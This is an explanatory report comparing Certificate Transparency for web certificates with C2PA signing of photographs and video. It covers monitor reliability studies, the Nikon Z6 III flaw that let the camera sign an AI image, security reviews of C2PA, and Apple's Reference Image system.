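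Fina told Cloudflare that it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It also said that the secret keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, which Cloudflare could not verify. To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed its key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence of such an attack, but says it could not have seen some kinds of interception.

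Microsoft trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not, so the exposure was mostly limited to Windows programs that use Microsoft's trust list. Hurst counted about 201 unexpired Fina certificates, less than 0.00002 percent of the total, and argues that Fina did not meet Microsoft's requirement that an authority provide "broad value" to its customers. Like Google in the DigiNotar attack, Cloudflare was not a customer of the authority at fault.

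Cloudflare runs a CT log of its own and offers its customers a monitoring service, and it still missed the certificates. It gives three reasons:

- Its alert system did not work for certificates issued to an internet address instead of a domain name.
- It owns so many names that staff could not review all the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

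A company with a single domain would have received far fewer alerts and might have noticed sooner, but it would also have been less likely to have anyone who understood the alert.

The discovery also depended partly on luck. Most programs that look up internet addresses do not require timestamps, so the certificates would have worked there just as well if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare wants these programs to require timestamps, as browsers do. Hurst suggests requiring short lives for certificates that cover an internet address. Let's Encrypt's certificates of this kind last about six days, whereas Fina's were valid for a year.

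### Whether monitors see everything

Most website owners rely on someone else to monitor the certificate logs, because running a monitor means downloading every entry in every log. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that this meant about 15 million entries a day in 2022. They tested six monitoring services by asking each one for all the certificates of about 4,000 domains, every day for 52 days in early 2020. They then pooled the results into a set of 964,050 different certificates and checked which ones each service had missed.

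| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned | Time to return nearly all new certificates it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 days |

Sun and colleagues summarise this as monitors missing 8.4 to 65.7 percent of certificates, but that range overstates the problem for most of the services. A certificate counts as missed in the first column if it was absent from a single day's results. Most of SSLMate's misses came from searches that returned an error, so the user would have known to try again. The second column matters more, because a service can't alert anyone to a certificate that never appears in its results. By that measure, four of the six services did well. The other two were unreliable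 because Entrust's returned at most 5,000 results per search and Facebook's lost certificates between pages of results.

Ayer had already disputed an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion that Kimura (2023) started with a question, Ayer wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's multi-page answers and had counted certificates that no browser would accept. When asked, they could not name one properly logged certificate that SSLMate had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but the later test supports the claim about SSLMate, since it found no certificates permanently missing. At least for people who relied on Entrust or Facebook in 2020, the test doesn't support Ayer's broader conclusion that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem.

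Even with a reliable monitor, an attacker can use a false certificate until the monitor reports it and the owner reads the alert and gets the certificate blocked. The attack in Iran did its damage in under four weeks, so an alert after 34 days would have come too late.

Dahlberg and Pulls proposed a way for domain owners to check that a monitor has left nothing out. The log would put each batch of new certificates into an additional, smaller tree, sorted by domain name read from right to left, so that all the names under example.com are adjacent. To prove its report complete, a monitor would show the owner the entries just before and after that group, with an inclusion proof for each. If only the reported certificates lie between those two entries, none are missing. The proposal requires log operators to change what they sign, and none had done so when Dahlberg and Pulls wrote.

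### Who can be held to account

Treitz analyzes what Certificate Transparency (CT) proves about responsibility when some participants are dishonest, using Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a system for possible attacks or proves that there are none. In this analysis, a system provides accountability if its evidence always identifies every party that caused a browser to accept a false certificate and never identifies an innocent one.

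CT passes this test only if the logs are honest and an honest monitor has a correct list of the certificates the owner ordered. A false certificate can then be traced to the authority that signed it. If the logs may be dishonest too, Tamarin finds an attack in which an authority issues a false certificate and the logs sign timestamps for it but hide the entry from the monitor, which therefore can't report it. Since each certificate needs timestamps from two operators, the attacker needs two dishonest operators, and browsers currently accept only seven or eight. Users still have to trust these operators, though there are far fewer of them to watch than the hundreds of authorities.

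Chrome has a partial remedy called SCT auditing. Some users let Chrome send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks whether the logs really contain them. Treitz proves that users no longer have to trust the logs for certificates in the sample, although they do have to trust Google's monitor. If each use of a hidden certificate has a probability *p* of being sampled, the chance of catching it after *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for the chance that at least one of *n* authorities fails. If *p* were 1 in 100,000, an attack on 300,000 people, about as many as the internet addresses affected in Iran, would have a 95 percent chance of being discovered, compared with 0.1 percent for an attack on 100 people. Sampling therefore protects against mass surveillance much better than against an attack on a few journalists.

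An older proposal, gossiping, would have browsers share the signed roots they receive, so an operator couldn't show different trees to different people. Treitz finds that this would expose a dishonest log but might not expose the authority, because a monitor that sees only the root never sees the false certificate. Treitz also models an addition in which monitors sign receipts for what they have seen, so they can't later deny having received a certificate. The evidence can then identify a dishonest authority, log or monitor. Nobody has turned that idea into a practical system.

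### How HTTPS spread

The logs work because browser makers can make a rule and enforce it. They gained that power while moving the web to HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and requires a certificate. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40 percent in late 2015 to about 80 percent by 2020.

Certificates first became free and easy to get. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and provided software that obtains and renews certificates automatically. By September 2025 the organisation behind it accounted for 46.5 percent of unexpired precertificates, by Hurst's count. Browsers then discouraged websites from going without a certificate. From January 2017 Chrome marked unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it marked all unencrypted pages that way. The order probably mattered, since a warning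 is easier to justify when site owners can fix the problem for free.

Public logging spread in much the same way. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google announced in 2016 that Chrome would require logging for all new certificates from October 2017. Few authorities responded, and Google moved the date to April 2018. The five largest authorities, which issued 99 percent of certificates, had had years to log voluntarily, but they sharply increased their logging only in the last weeks before the new deadline.

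In *SoK*, a survey of systems based on public logs, Hicks (2023) similarly concludes that transparency in general prevents misbehavior only when there is also some outside means of holding people responsible. Hicks cites research on English local government, where replacing formal audits with a duty to publish data weakened accountability. In CT, browsers hold certificate authorities responsible by threatening to remove them from their trust lists.

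The drawback is that this system concentrates power. A website doesn't know which browser a visitor uses when it sends its certificate, so every site needs timestamps that Chrome accepts. Treitz concludes that Google essentially decides which logs count, even for other browsers, and Google runs some of those logs itself.

### Who could enforce rules for signed media

No company controls photographs and video the way browser makers control website certificates, but several have partial control. Apple and Google make the software on nearly all smartphones and could have every phone camera sign by default, which would do for photographers what Let's Encrypt did for websites. The large social media platforms decide whether to keep a manifest when a file is uploaded and whether to show it to viewers, so they are the closest equivalent to browsers. C2PA controls its trust list and can set conditions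 for the authorities on it.

Warning users about unsigned pictures is harder than warning them about unencrypted sites. A browser can warn about every unencrypted site because an honest operator can get a certificate within minutes. A platform that warned about every unsigned picture would flag nearly everything, including all photographs taken before signing existed, which can no longer be signed at capture. Platforms could more reasonably begin with narrow rules, such as a warning on an unsigned clip attributed to an agency known to sign all its footage.

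### What a log for signed media could show

C2PA's May 2025 specification has no logging requirement like the browsers'. A validator can rate a manifest Trusted even if neither the manifest nor the signer's certificate has ever appeared in a public log. An authority or a camera maker could publish such a log voluntarily, but a validator that follows the specification would not check it.

A log of the certificates issued to signers would be the most direct copy of CT. If an authority issued a certificate in ANI's name to an impostor, the agency could find it in the log and complain. Finding it would be somewhat harder than on the web, where each domain name has only one owner, because two organisations can share a name and an impostor can choose a similar one. A certificate log would not help detect a stolen key, since the thief uses a correctly issued certificate.

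To expose the use of a stolen signing key, the log would need an entry for every signed file. A news agency could then look for signatures it had not made, and an authority would have the reliable dates it now lacks when deciding how far back to revoke. But cameras are often offline when they take a picture, and a public list of who signed what and when could endanger photographers. Web certificate logs already leak this kind of information. Scheitle and colleagues created website names that appeared only in CT logs, and strangers began probing them within minutes.

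Neither kind of log would do much to help a person who appears in a fake, though this is an inference from how the logs work, not a finding from any study. CT helps a website's owner because every certificate that can be used against the site has to contain the site's name, so the owner knows what to search for. A fake video of India's defence minister doesn't have to create a log entry with the minister's name. If the forger leaves the video unsigned, it never reaches a log. If a commercial AI generator signs it, the entry names the generator's owner, who has broken none of the log's rules, and the minister's staff would have no reason to search for that name.

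## Security reviews and failures of signed photographs and video

Signed photographs have a much shorter history than website certificates, but a camera has already signed a picture it did not take, and a security review has found serious weaknesses in the C2PA standard. Web engineers encountered several of these weaknesses years ago and fixed most of them. Others have no real counterpart on the web, because nobody else can check a signer's claims about the event photographed.

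### A camera that signed an AI image

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6 III camera, which became the first Nikon product to sign pictures under the C2PA standard. Nikon (2025) aimed the service mainly at media organisations and told users it would let them prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. Owners applied online for a certificate and loaded it onto the camera.

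About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the proof was unreliable. Using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture, he got it to sign an image that came almost entirely from another camera without a certificate. Within weeks he also got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

Horshack bypassed the camera's cryptography without cracking it, as Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out. The signature on the pug picture was genuine and made with the right key, but the camera's software had not ensured that the picture came from its own sensor. DigiNotar's hardware security module had failed in the same way. Nikon had meant to leave pictures edited in the camera without provenance data, so its engineers may just have overlooked multiple exposures.

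Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. Later that month it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, said the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost the credentials on everything they had signed, though the loss was small because the service had run for only nine days before the suspension. If a similar fault had been discovered after five years, a news agency would have lost the credentials on much of its signed archive.

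Cameras that already had certificates could keep signing after the suspension until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which then removed the certificate. According to Nikon's manual, a camera will still display its certificate as valid after the owner revokes it, until the camera is reconnected. A camera may stay offline for months, whereas browser makers can block a bad certificate on most computers within days.

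Horshack hoped that a software update would fix the fault and let Nikon issue new certificates. On 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

### What C2PA sets out to guarantee

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is the most thorough outside examination of the C2PA standard. It covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and C2PA's product certification programme. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor, has been a prominent critic of C2PA for some time. That is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but the team supports its main findings with example files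 and a formal analysis like Treitz's of Certificate Transparency.

C2PA describes its purpose broadly. In the words of C2PA's own overview, the specification is meant to tackle "the extraordinary challenge of trusting media". Golaszewski and colleagues found only two security claims in the specification itself:

1. Claim integrity: a validator can detect tampering with the manifest.
2. Weak file integrity: a validator can detect changes to the file, except in the parts that the signer has left unprotected.

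They added three goals that they think any such system needs:

3. Timestamp agreement: the signing device and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
4. Validator consistency: validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
5. Strong file integrity: a validator can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata such as a location.

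Protection against removal is on neither list. C2PA states openly that it offers none against someone who deletes the whole manifest.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, but they did not show that anyone could alter the visible picture in a signed photograph while keeping someone else's signature intact. In their four published examples, they changed a time-stamp, changed a location, found a tool that accepted a revoked certificate, and found a genuine file that had stopped validating.

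The broad conclusion depends largely on revocation. Someone with a compromised key can sign anything, and all five goals fail if validators don't check whether the certificate has been revoked. The first two goals hold up much better when the signer's key is safe.

### Revoked certificates that still pass

Nikon revoked its certificates, but this had little effect on people who used the usual tools because C2PA leaves revocation checks optional. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues ran an AI image signed by Horshack's camera through two validators that C2PA had certified. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a user who saw both results would not have known which to believe.

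They date the revocation to November 2025, but September is more likely. PetaPixel reported in September that Horshack's signed images already failed when somebody made a validator check for revocation. November is also less than six months before 23 April 2026, the date on the review.

C2PA's software kit already included code to check for revoked certificates, but the available tools left it off by default. Horshack asked the developers of one such tool, c2patool, to turn it on. Nikon could not do this itself, and Horshack told PetaPixel that the company had done "everything they possibly could". The companies that issued false website certificates in 2011 had a similar problem, because revoking a certificate protected only people whose browsers acted on the revocation.

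C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because a validator that queries an authority about a certificate reveals that someone is examining a file signed with it. But where C2PA allows a check, validators may use only these online queries, not downloaded revocation lists. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the lists protect privacy better, because a validator can search its own copy without querying the authority. Browser makers moved to downloaded lists partly for this reason.

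Storing the authority's reply in the file, as C2PA recommends, avoids the privacy problem, but a reply from the day of signing can't reveal a theft or fault discovered later. In the Nikon case, a stored reply would have confirmed that the certificate was good, because it was still good when the camera signed the first false pictures.

### Dates and places outside the signature

The date given for a picture can change its meaning. Someone can cause alarm by presenting a photograph of an old disaster as today's news, and a government can dismiss evidence of a current event as years old.

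C2PA's time-stamps offer less protection than they appear to. The signing software signs the manifest, and a time-stamp authority then certifies when that signature existed. Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the altered dates with no warning that they might not be original. Validators may even accept two conflicting time-stamps.

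The damage is probably limited, because an honest time-stamp authority certifies only the present time. A replacement time-stamp should therefore be able to make a signature look newer than it is, but not older. That still matters for news, where people often pass off old pictures as new. It also makes time-stamps less reliable for one of their main uses, showing whether someone signed a file before or after a key was stolen.

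Certificate Transparency avoids the problem because the authority signs the final certificate with the logs' timestamps already in it, so nobody can replace them afterwards. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest a similar approach for media, which includes time-stamped statements in the data that the signer signs.

Location data is vulnerable in a different way, because the specification lets a signer leave part of a file, called an exclusion range, out of the protected data. This is again for privacy, since a photographer may need to delete a picture's location without invalidating everything else. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts its GPS data in this range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed Pixel picture, and a certified validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

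Website certificates have no such gap, since the authority's signature covers the names, dates and other details that a browser relies on. Photographs need some way to remove a location, especially when the photographer or the subject is in danger. Golaszewski and colleagues propose extra signatures that would let someone delete data but would reveal whether it had been replaced. A simpler but partial remedy is possible if validators stop displaying unprotected data next to verified data. Young and colleagues ask for this in the Microsoft study, which recommends that platforms distinguish secure from insecure provenance information.

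They also fear that the law may have the opposite effect. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications. Young and colleagues point out that ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, could qualify.

### A genuine image that stopped validating

The Arizona Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, took part in a C2PA pilot. One of the pilot's images validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in both the Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect, although nobody had changed the file.

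Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and say that some signed media became unverifiable within months. Time-stamps are supposed to prevent this, so either the signer's software had not obtained a usable one, or the validators had stopped accepting a certificate the file depended on.

American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and broadcasters to keep records of political advertisements for two years. A signature that fails after one year is of little use for either kind of record. It may also do harm, because someone who wants to dismiss a genuine election notice can truthfully report that it failed an authenticity check.

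A website's owner can replace an expired certificate. Arizona could re-sign its own copy of the image, but not the copies people had already downloaded, so a media system has to get its time-stamps and its rules for old certificates right before people depend on it.

### Validators that disagree and what certification covers

Golaszewski and colleagues found more disagreements like the one between the two validators over Horshack's image. One tool marked some files valid and another marked them invalid, and tools gave conflicting results about whether AI had made an image. The researchers attribute these disagreements to missing information in the files, such as the version of the specification the signer had followed, and to rules that leave too much to each developer.

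Browsers also disagree about whom to trust. Microsoft trusted the Croatian authority Fina when Chrome, Firefox and Apple did not, and each company could explain its decision. Golaszewski and colleagues' goal of consistency allows for this difference because it applies only to tools with the same trust lists. When such tools disagree, at least one has misread the file or the specification.

C2PA's conformance programme, which began in 2025, certifies signing products, validators and certificate authorities, and publishes a register of those that pass. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 and found that it relied largely on what companies reported about their own products. The programme's staff did not test how products worked or read their source code, and there were no defined security requirements for validators. DigiNotar was audited yearly by an outside auditor, although those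 audits were not a strong safeguard either.

Young and colleagues are more favourable. They describe the programme as a transparent process for issuing and revoking certificates and regularly updating the trust list, and call it a foundation for high-confidence validation. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it is hardly neutral. However, Young and colleagues mostly describe what the programme is designed to govern, while Golaszewski and colleagues describe how it checked products in practice.

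The programme does have one advantage over the early web, a short trust list. The blogger Sean Goedecke counted 26 certificates on it. If each belonged to a separate authority with a 0.1 percent chance of letting in an impostor in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 2.6 percent. For the 600 authorities that browsers once trusted, it would be about 45 percent. The advantage will shrink as more companies join.

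### Which results deserve high confidence

Young and colleagues also examined the standard, asking what a checker could safely conclude about a file whose maker had combined a signed manifest, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint here is a "soft" hash, which stays the same after small changes to the file, unlike the hash in a signature. A checker can therefore use fingerprints to find near-copies of a picture in a database, but two different pictures can share a fingerprint.

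The study assumes favourable conditions. An AI service makes and signs the file in a secure data centre, and stores the manifest in a database where both the watermark's number and the fingerprint can lead back to it. Young and colleagues then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors, and rated each one. Press reports that only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence are correct. The study's appendix shows where those 20 come from:

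| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present and matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present but does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

Each combination counts once in these numbers, however common or rare it is, so they do not show that the methods work for a third of all files. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no recoverable provenance until C2PA is more widely used.

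An intact manifest from a trusted signer is enough for high confidence, regardless of the watermark and fingerprint. The four other high-confidence results all depend on a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint alone produces high confidence.

The requirement for an exact match greatly limits how much a watermark can help. If a website deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data untouched, the watermark can restore full confidence in the picture. But if the site also compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches, and a checker can't tell from the hash whether the change was harmless. The watermark may still lead an investigator to the original, which is often what a journalist needs, but somebody then has to compare the two pictures.

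"High confidence" means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that its provenance statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues were willing to call those statements accurate only when Microsoft had generated and signed the content online, because Microsoft's own service had then made the content and written the record.

They recommend that tools for the public display only high-confidence results, and that forensic investigators get access to the rest. This would prevent many misunderstandings, but for now it would leave the public with no result for most files. They expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat even good implementations of all three methods.

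In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed that a file's manifest and watermark can contradict each other. An image can have a valid manifest that mentions only ordinary editing and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made. A procedure that skips the watermark when the manifest is intact saves time but can hide such a conflict.

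### Signing on devices their owners control

Microsoft could vouch for its own cloud service because its administrators want the service to work properly. Young and colleagues distrust conventional offline devices because the owner of a camera or laptop may want it not to work properly.

Personal computers are the hardest devices to secure. Their owners usually have complete control of the operating system and can replace or alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop them from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Young and colleagues think that a secure solution would require developers to redesign most applications so that parts of them run in protected hardware that accepts data only from approved sources.

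Phones are more promising than cameras. Android and iOS isolate applications from each other and from the phone's owner, and can detect whether someone has removed the built-in restrictions. They can also report cryptographically that the expected signing program is running unmodified. Expensive press cameras may contain secure chips that cheaper cameras lack.

This problem is less serious for web servers. A website's owner also controls the computer that holds its key, but misusing the key mainly harms the website. A camera owner who misuses a key can exploit the manufacturer's reputation to deceive people about the rest of the world.

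Accepting only signatures made online would be safest, but it would exclude many of the people who most need them. Young and colleagues mention high-risk situations and places with unreliable internet access. For example, someone who films an attack on civilians during a communications blackout can only sign on the device.

As a compromise, C2PA grades signers by security level. Its conformance programme defines the levels, and certificates have been able to state them since version 2.3. A validator could then treat a picture from a secure phone differently from one signed on a laptop. But when Young and colleagues wrote, C2PA had no guidance on how the levels should affect what viewers see. If one platform hides low-security manifests and another displays them without comment, the levels could add to the confusion.

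Security levels also describe protections that the manufacturer knows about. Nikon presumably believed that the Z6 III signed only its own pictures. A high rating in August 2025 would have made Horshack's pug image look more trustworthy until someone lowered the rating.

Extended Validation certificates were a comparable attempt on the web, and their stricter checks did not stop Thawte from issuing a precertificate for google.com.

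### Making genuine media look synthetic and the reverse

Some attacks leave every signature intact and exploit how people interpret the results. Young and colleagues call these reversal attacks because they make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine.

A genuine photograph can acquire an AI label through a trivial edit. If someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail, the tool may correctly sign the result as modified with AI. If a platform then shortens this record to "AI-generated", it discredits a picture of a real event even though nobody has forged anything. Hive's detector discredited Benjamin Netanyahu's coffee video in much the same way when it flagged the video because of its blurred background.

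Young and colleagues propose showing viewers more of the manifest, including a small picture of the original with the edited area marked, so that they can judge whether the change matters. This works only if the editing tool recorded those details, the platform kept them, and viewers look at them. The approach gives investigators a way to find out what the alteration was, which a detector score alone can't provide.

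The opposite attack gives a synthetic picture a manifest that describes it as a camera photograph, signed with a stolen or misused certificate. A validator can reject the fake if someone has reported the theft or misuse and the trust list or revocation data are up to date. Otherwise even a well-designed validator will display the false claim. This resembles the false Google certificate that people in Iran encountered in 2011, except that Google knew which certificates it had ordered, whereas a camera manufacturer usually has no record of the pictures its customers have taken.

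Visible labels are even easier to abuse. Anyone can paste a copy of the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no manifest, just as fraudulent websites have long displayed pictures of padlocks. Browser makers were able to respond by showing security information in a part of the window that websites don't control. Social media platforms could likewise place provenance labels outside the picture and make clear that an icon inside it means nothing.

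### Faults that engineering can fix and claims that nobody can check

The faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found mostly concern facts that a better system could establish. Software can determine whether an authority has revoked a certificate, whether a timestamp is the original one and whether somebody has changed a location. Developers can test their validators on the same files until the verdicts agree. Archives can preserve the evidence needed to check old signatures. None of this requires a scientific advance, though all of it takes effort and some of it reduces privacy.

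According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, published in January 2026, incorporated some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until it requires revocation checks and outside audits of certified products, secures its time-stamps, and protects whole files.

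That advice seems right for anyone who would treat a green tick as proof on its own. It is probably too strict for a newsroom that uses a signature as one piece of evidence and can call the photographer. A newsroom can also turn on revocation checks and ignore any location that the signature doesn't cover.

Better engineering will do less to ensure that what people sign is true. The basic claim in a website certificate is that the holder of a key controls a particular domain name. An authority can test this, for example by asking the applicant to put a random value on the website and then checking that it is there. If the authority makes a mistake, the domain's real owner can find the certificate in a public log and object.

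A manifest may include a claim that a camera recorded a scene at a certain time, or that a person edited a picture without AI. No authority can repeat the event to check such a claim. C2PA also does not require signers to disclose that AI made their content, so a manifest can mislead by omission.

The Nikon case has elements of both problems. A software update could close the gap in the multiple-exposure mode, but viewers would still have to trust Nikon that no similar gap remained. Manufacturers can make false claims harder to produce. For example, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the check works for still photographs but not for video. A scene staged with actors would correctly pass it, because the actors are three-dimensional.

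For claims of this kind, people have to judge the signer. An agency such as ANI has a reputation to lose if somebody catches it signing staged footage, and its editors can question the camera operator. A stranger with a certified camera may have neither a reputation nor an editor, even though the same validator would rate both signatures as Trusted.

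## Audits of signing and labelling on cameras, platforms and AI generators

Camera makers and publishers use the C2PA standard to sign genuine content so that people can check where it came from, and AI companies use it to sign what their generators make so that platforms can label it. The file format is the same in both cases, but a press photographer wants the manifest to reach the viewer, while someone passing off an AI image as a photograph wants it removed.

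Marking AI output is much more widespread than signing genuine pictures. OpenAI and Google attach manifests to images from their generators. TikTok had labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-made by July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Signing at capture is still limited to certain cameras and a few phones, and on some the owner has to turn it on.

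### Cameras and phones that sign

PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, published in August 2026, lists Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon as brands that sign photographs as they are taken. It calls Google's Pixel 10, which has C2PA built into its camera app, the cheapest way to take a signed picture. The list somewhat overstates adoption, since Nikon's certificate service for the Z6 III was still disabled that month. A listed brand may also sign pictures on only some of its models.

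Signed video arrived later. In 2025, Sony's PXW-Z300 became the first camcorder to support C2PA, according to Kodera (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article for the Japanese site ITmedia. Sony has since extended video signing to its Cinema Line and some of its mirrorless cameras. These are mostly professional tools, so a bystander filming an event is unlikely to have one.

Phones take far more pictures, and Apple built its own system for them instead of adopting C2PA. Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image on 9 September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. A technical paper, Apple's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), and an analysis by Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights group WITNESS, explain how it works:

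1. The photographer switches to a special mode, and the camera sensor restarts in a state in which its own software can't alter the pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixel data with a secret key that it generated in the factory and never releases. A protected chip in the phone signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom.
3. The phone adds two time-stamps from Apple's servers, the latest one it received before the shot and another that it requests afterwards. The picture must date from between the two.
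4. If the photographer decides to "develop" this file, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data that, according to Apple, even its own staff can't see. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing that makes the picture viewable, and sign the result with Apple's key.

The photographer ends up with an ordinary photo, which can be edited freely, and a reference image to compare it with.

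The design addresses two faults that outsiders found in C2PA products. Apple's sensor signs the pixels before they reach the rest of the phone, which should prevent a failure like Nikon's. The signed data also includes both time-stamps, so nobody can swap them unnoticed, as Golaszewski and colleagues did with a C2PA time-stamp. Phones receive a new time-stamp every 15 minutes on average, depending on the network. A phone that had been offline for two days could date a picture only to within about two days, which would still show that the picture wasn't from last year.

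Apple argues that C2PA is vulnerable at any point in the editing chain and that viewers can't detect such a failure. The criticism has some merit, but C2PA and Apple's system serve partly different purposes. C2PA can record that an editor cropped and brightened a picture, while Apple's system leaves viewers to compare the original and edited versions by eye.

Apple's system also contains a detector. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, reports that an AI model scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. If pictures from one camera drift too far from what they should look like, Apple can revoke all the reference images from that sensor. This detector has an easier task than those in the public tests because it only needs to recognise the output of sensors that Apple designed. Apple also keeps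 how it works secret, so opponents can't study it. However, a false alarm could lead Apple to revoke an honest photographer's pictures.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the familiar objection that the camera could photograph a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud checks cover this. Sony's check for a three-dimensional subject at least addresses the problem for still photographs.

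For now, Apple's system will cover few pictures. It works only on the main camera of the two most expensive new iPhones, and only when the owner chooses the special mode. At launch, Apple left the feature out in China, citing regulatory requirements, and let users in the EU view reference images but not take them. Apple announced a way for other developers to display reference images on its operating systems, but the announcement does not mention Android or Windows. A newsroom may therefore need separate tools for pictures from iPhones and from C2PA cameras.

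### Newsrooms and governments

A signing camera helps the audience only if the newsroom's equipment keeps the manifest. Kodera reports from the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's Media Provenance Summit (Tokyo, 13 October 2026) that more of the photographs reaching broadcasters now come with manifests. Adobe's Premiere video editor supports the standard, but the specialised news-editing programs used in many newsrooms do not. Archive systems, video servers and the encoders that prepare a programme for broadcast also need to support it. Broadcasters call the goal "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, and Kodera expects it to take a long time.

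The number of steps matters because one incompatible program can break the chain. If clips pass through five systems that each preserve the manifest 90 percent of the time, only about 59 percent arrive with it intact (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Kodera recommends that broadcasters measure how many manifests survive their own workflow and require C2PA support in the equipment they buy. A newsroom that can't preserve the original manifest could still sign the finished report under its own name. Viewers would then know who published the report, but they would have to trust the newsroom about the footage in it.

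Kodera discusses Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced wartime AI disinformation, as part of a wider change in expectations of C2PA. People once hoped that signatures would help expose fakes, but now that AI video has few visible flaws, signing genuine content is more pressing.

The British government's communications service announced on 6 October 2026 that it would test Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Citizens, journalists and fact-checkers can upload a file to a free tool, such as Adobe's Inspect, to see whether the file came from an official channel and whether anyone has edited it.

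An office that signs nearly everything it publishes gives people reason to distrust an unsigned clip. A trial that covers only some content can't do that, because an unsigned clip may have been left out of the trial. The choice of tool also matters, because Inspect accepted Horshack's AI image after Nikon had revoked its certificates, and so might not protect the public if someone stole the government's signing key.

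Nobody seems to have published a count of how many photographs and videos in circulation carry a valid manifest. TikTok's figure of 3 billion labels can't substitute for one, because it covers only AI content, combines manifests with watermarks and labels added by users, and comes without the total number of videos. Outside researchers would struggle to produce a good estimate, because platforms often remove manifests from the files they publish. The platforms could count manifests as files arrive. Until one of them does, the limited range of signing devices is the best evidence that the share of genuine media with a manifest is small.

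### The risk to photographers and their sources

WITNESS has supported signed photography for longer than most technology companies have. According to Gregory, it began developing secure camera tools about fifteen years ago with the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, partly because people were dismissing genuine footage from Syria as fake. But it has long insisted that proving a picture genuine should not require revealing who took it.

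Signing can expose a photographer, because the certificate may contain their name and the manifest may record where and when the picture was taken. Even without a name, two pictures signed with the same camera's key probably came from the same person, so if the police connect one to a protester, they can connect the other too. Gregory also considers location data a poor basis for verification because it is sensitive and often inaccurate.

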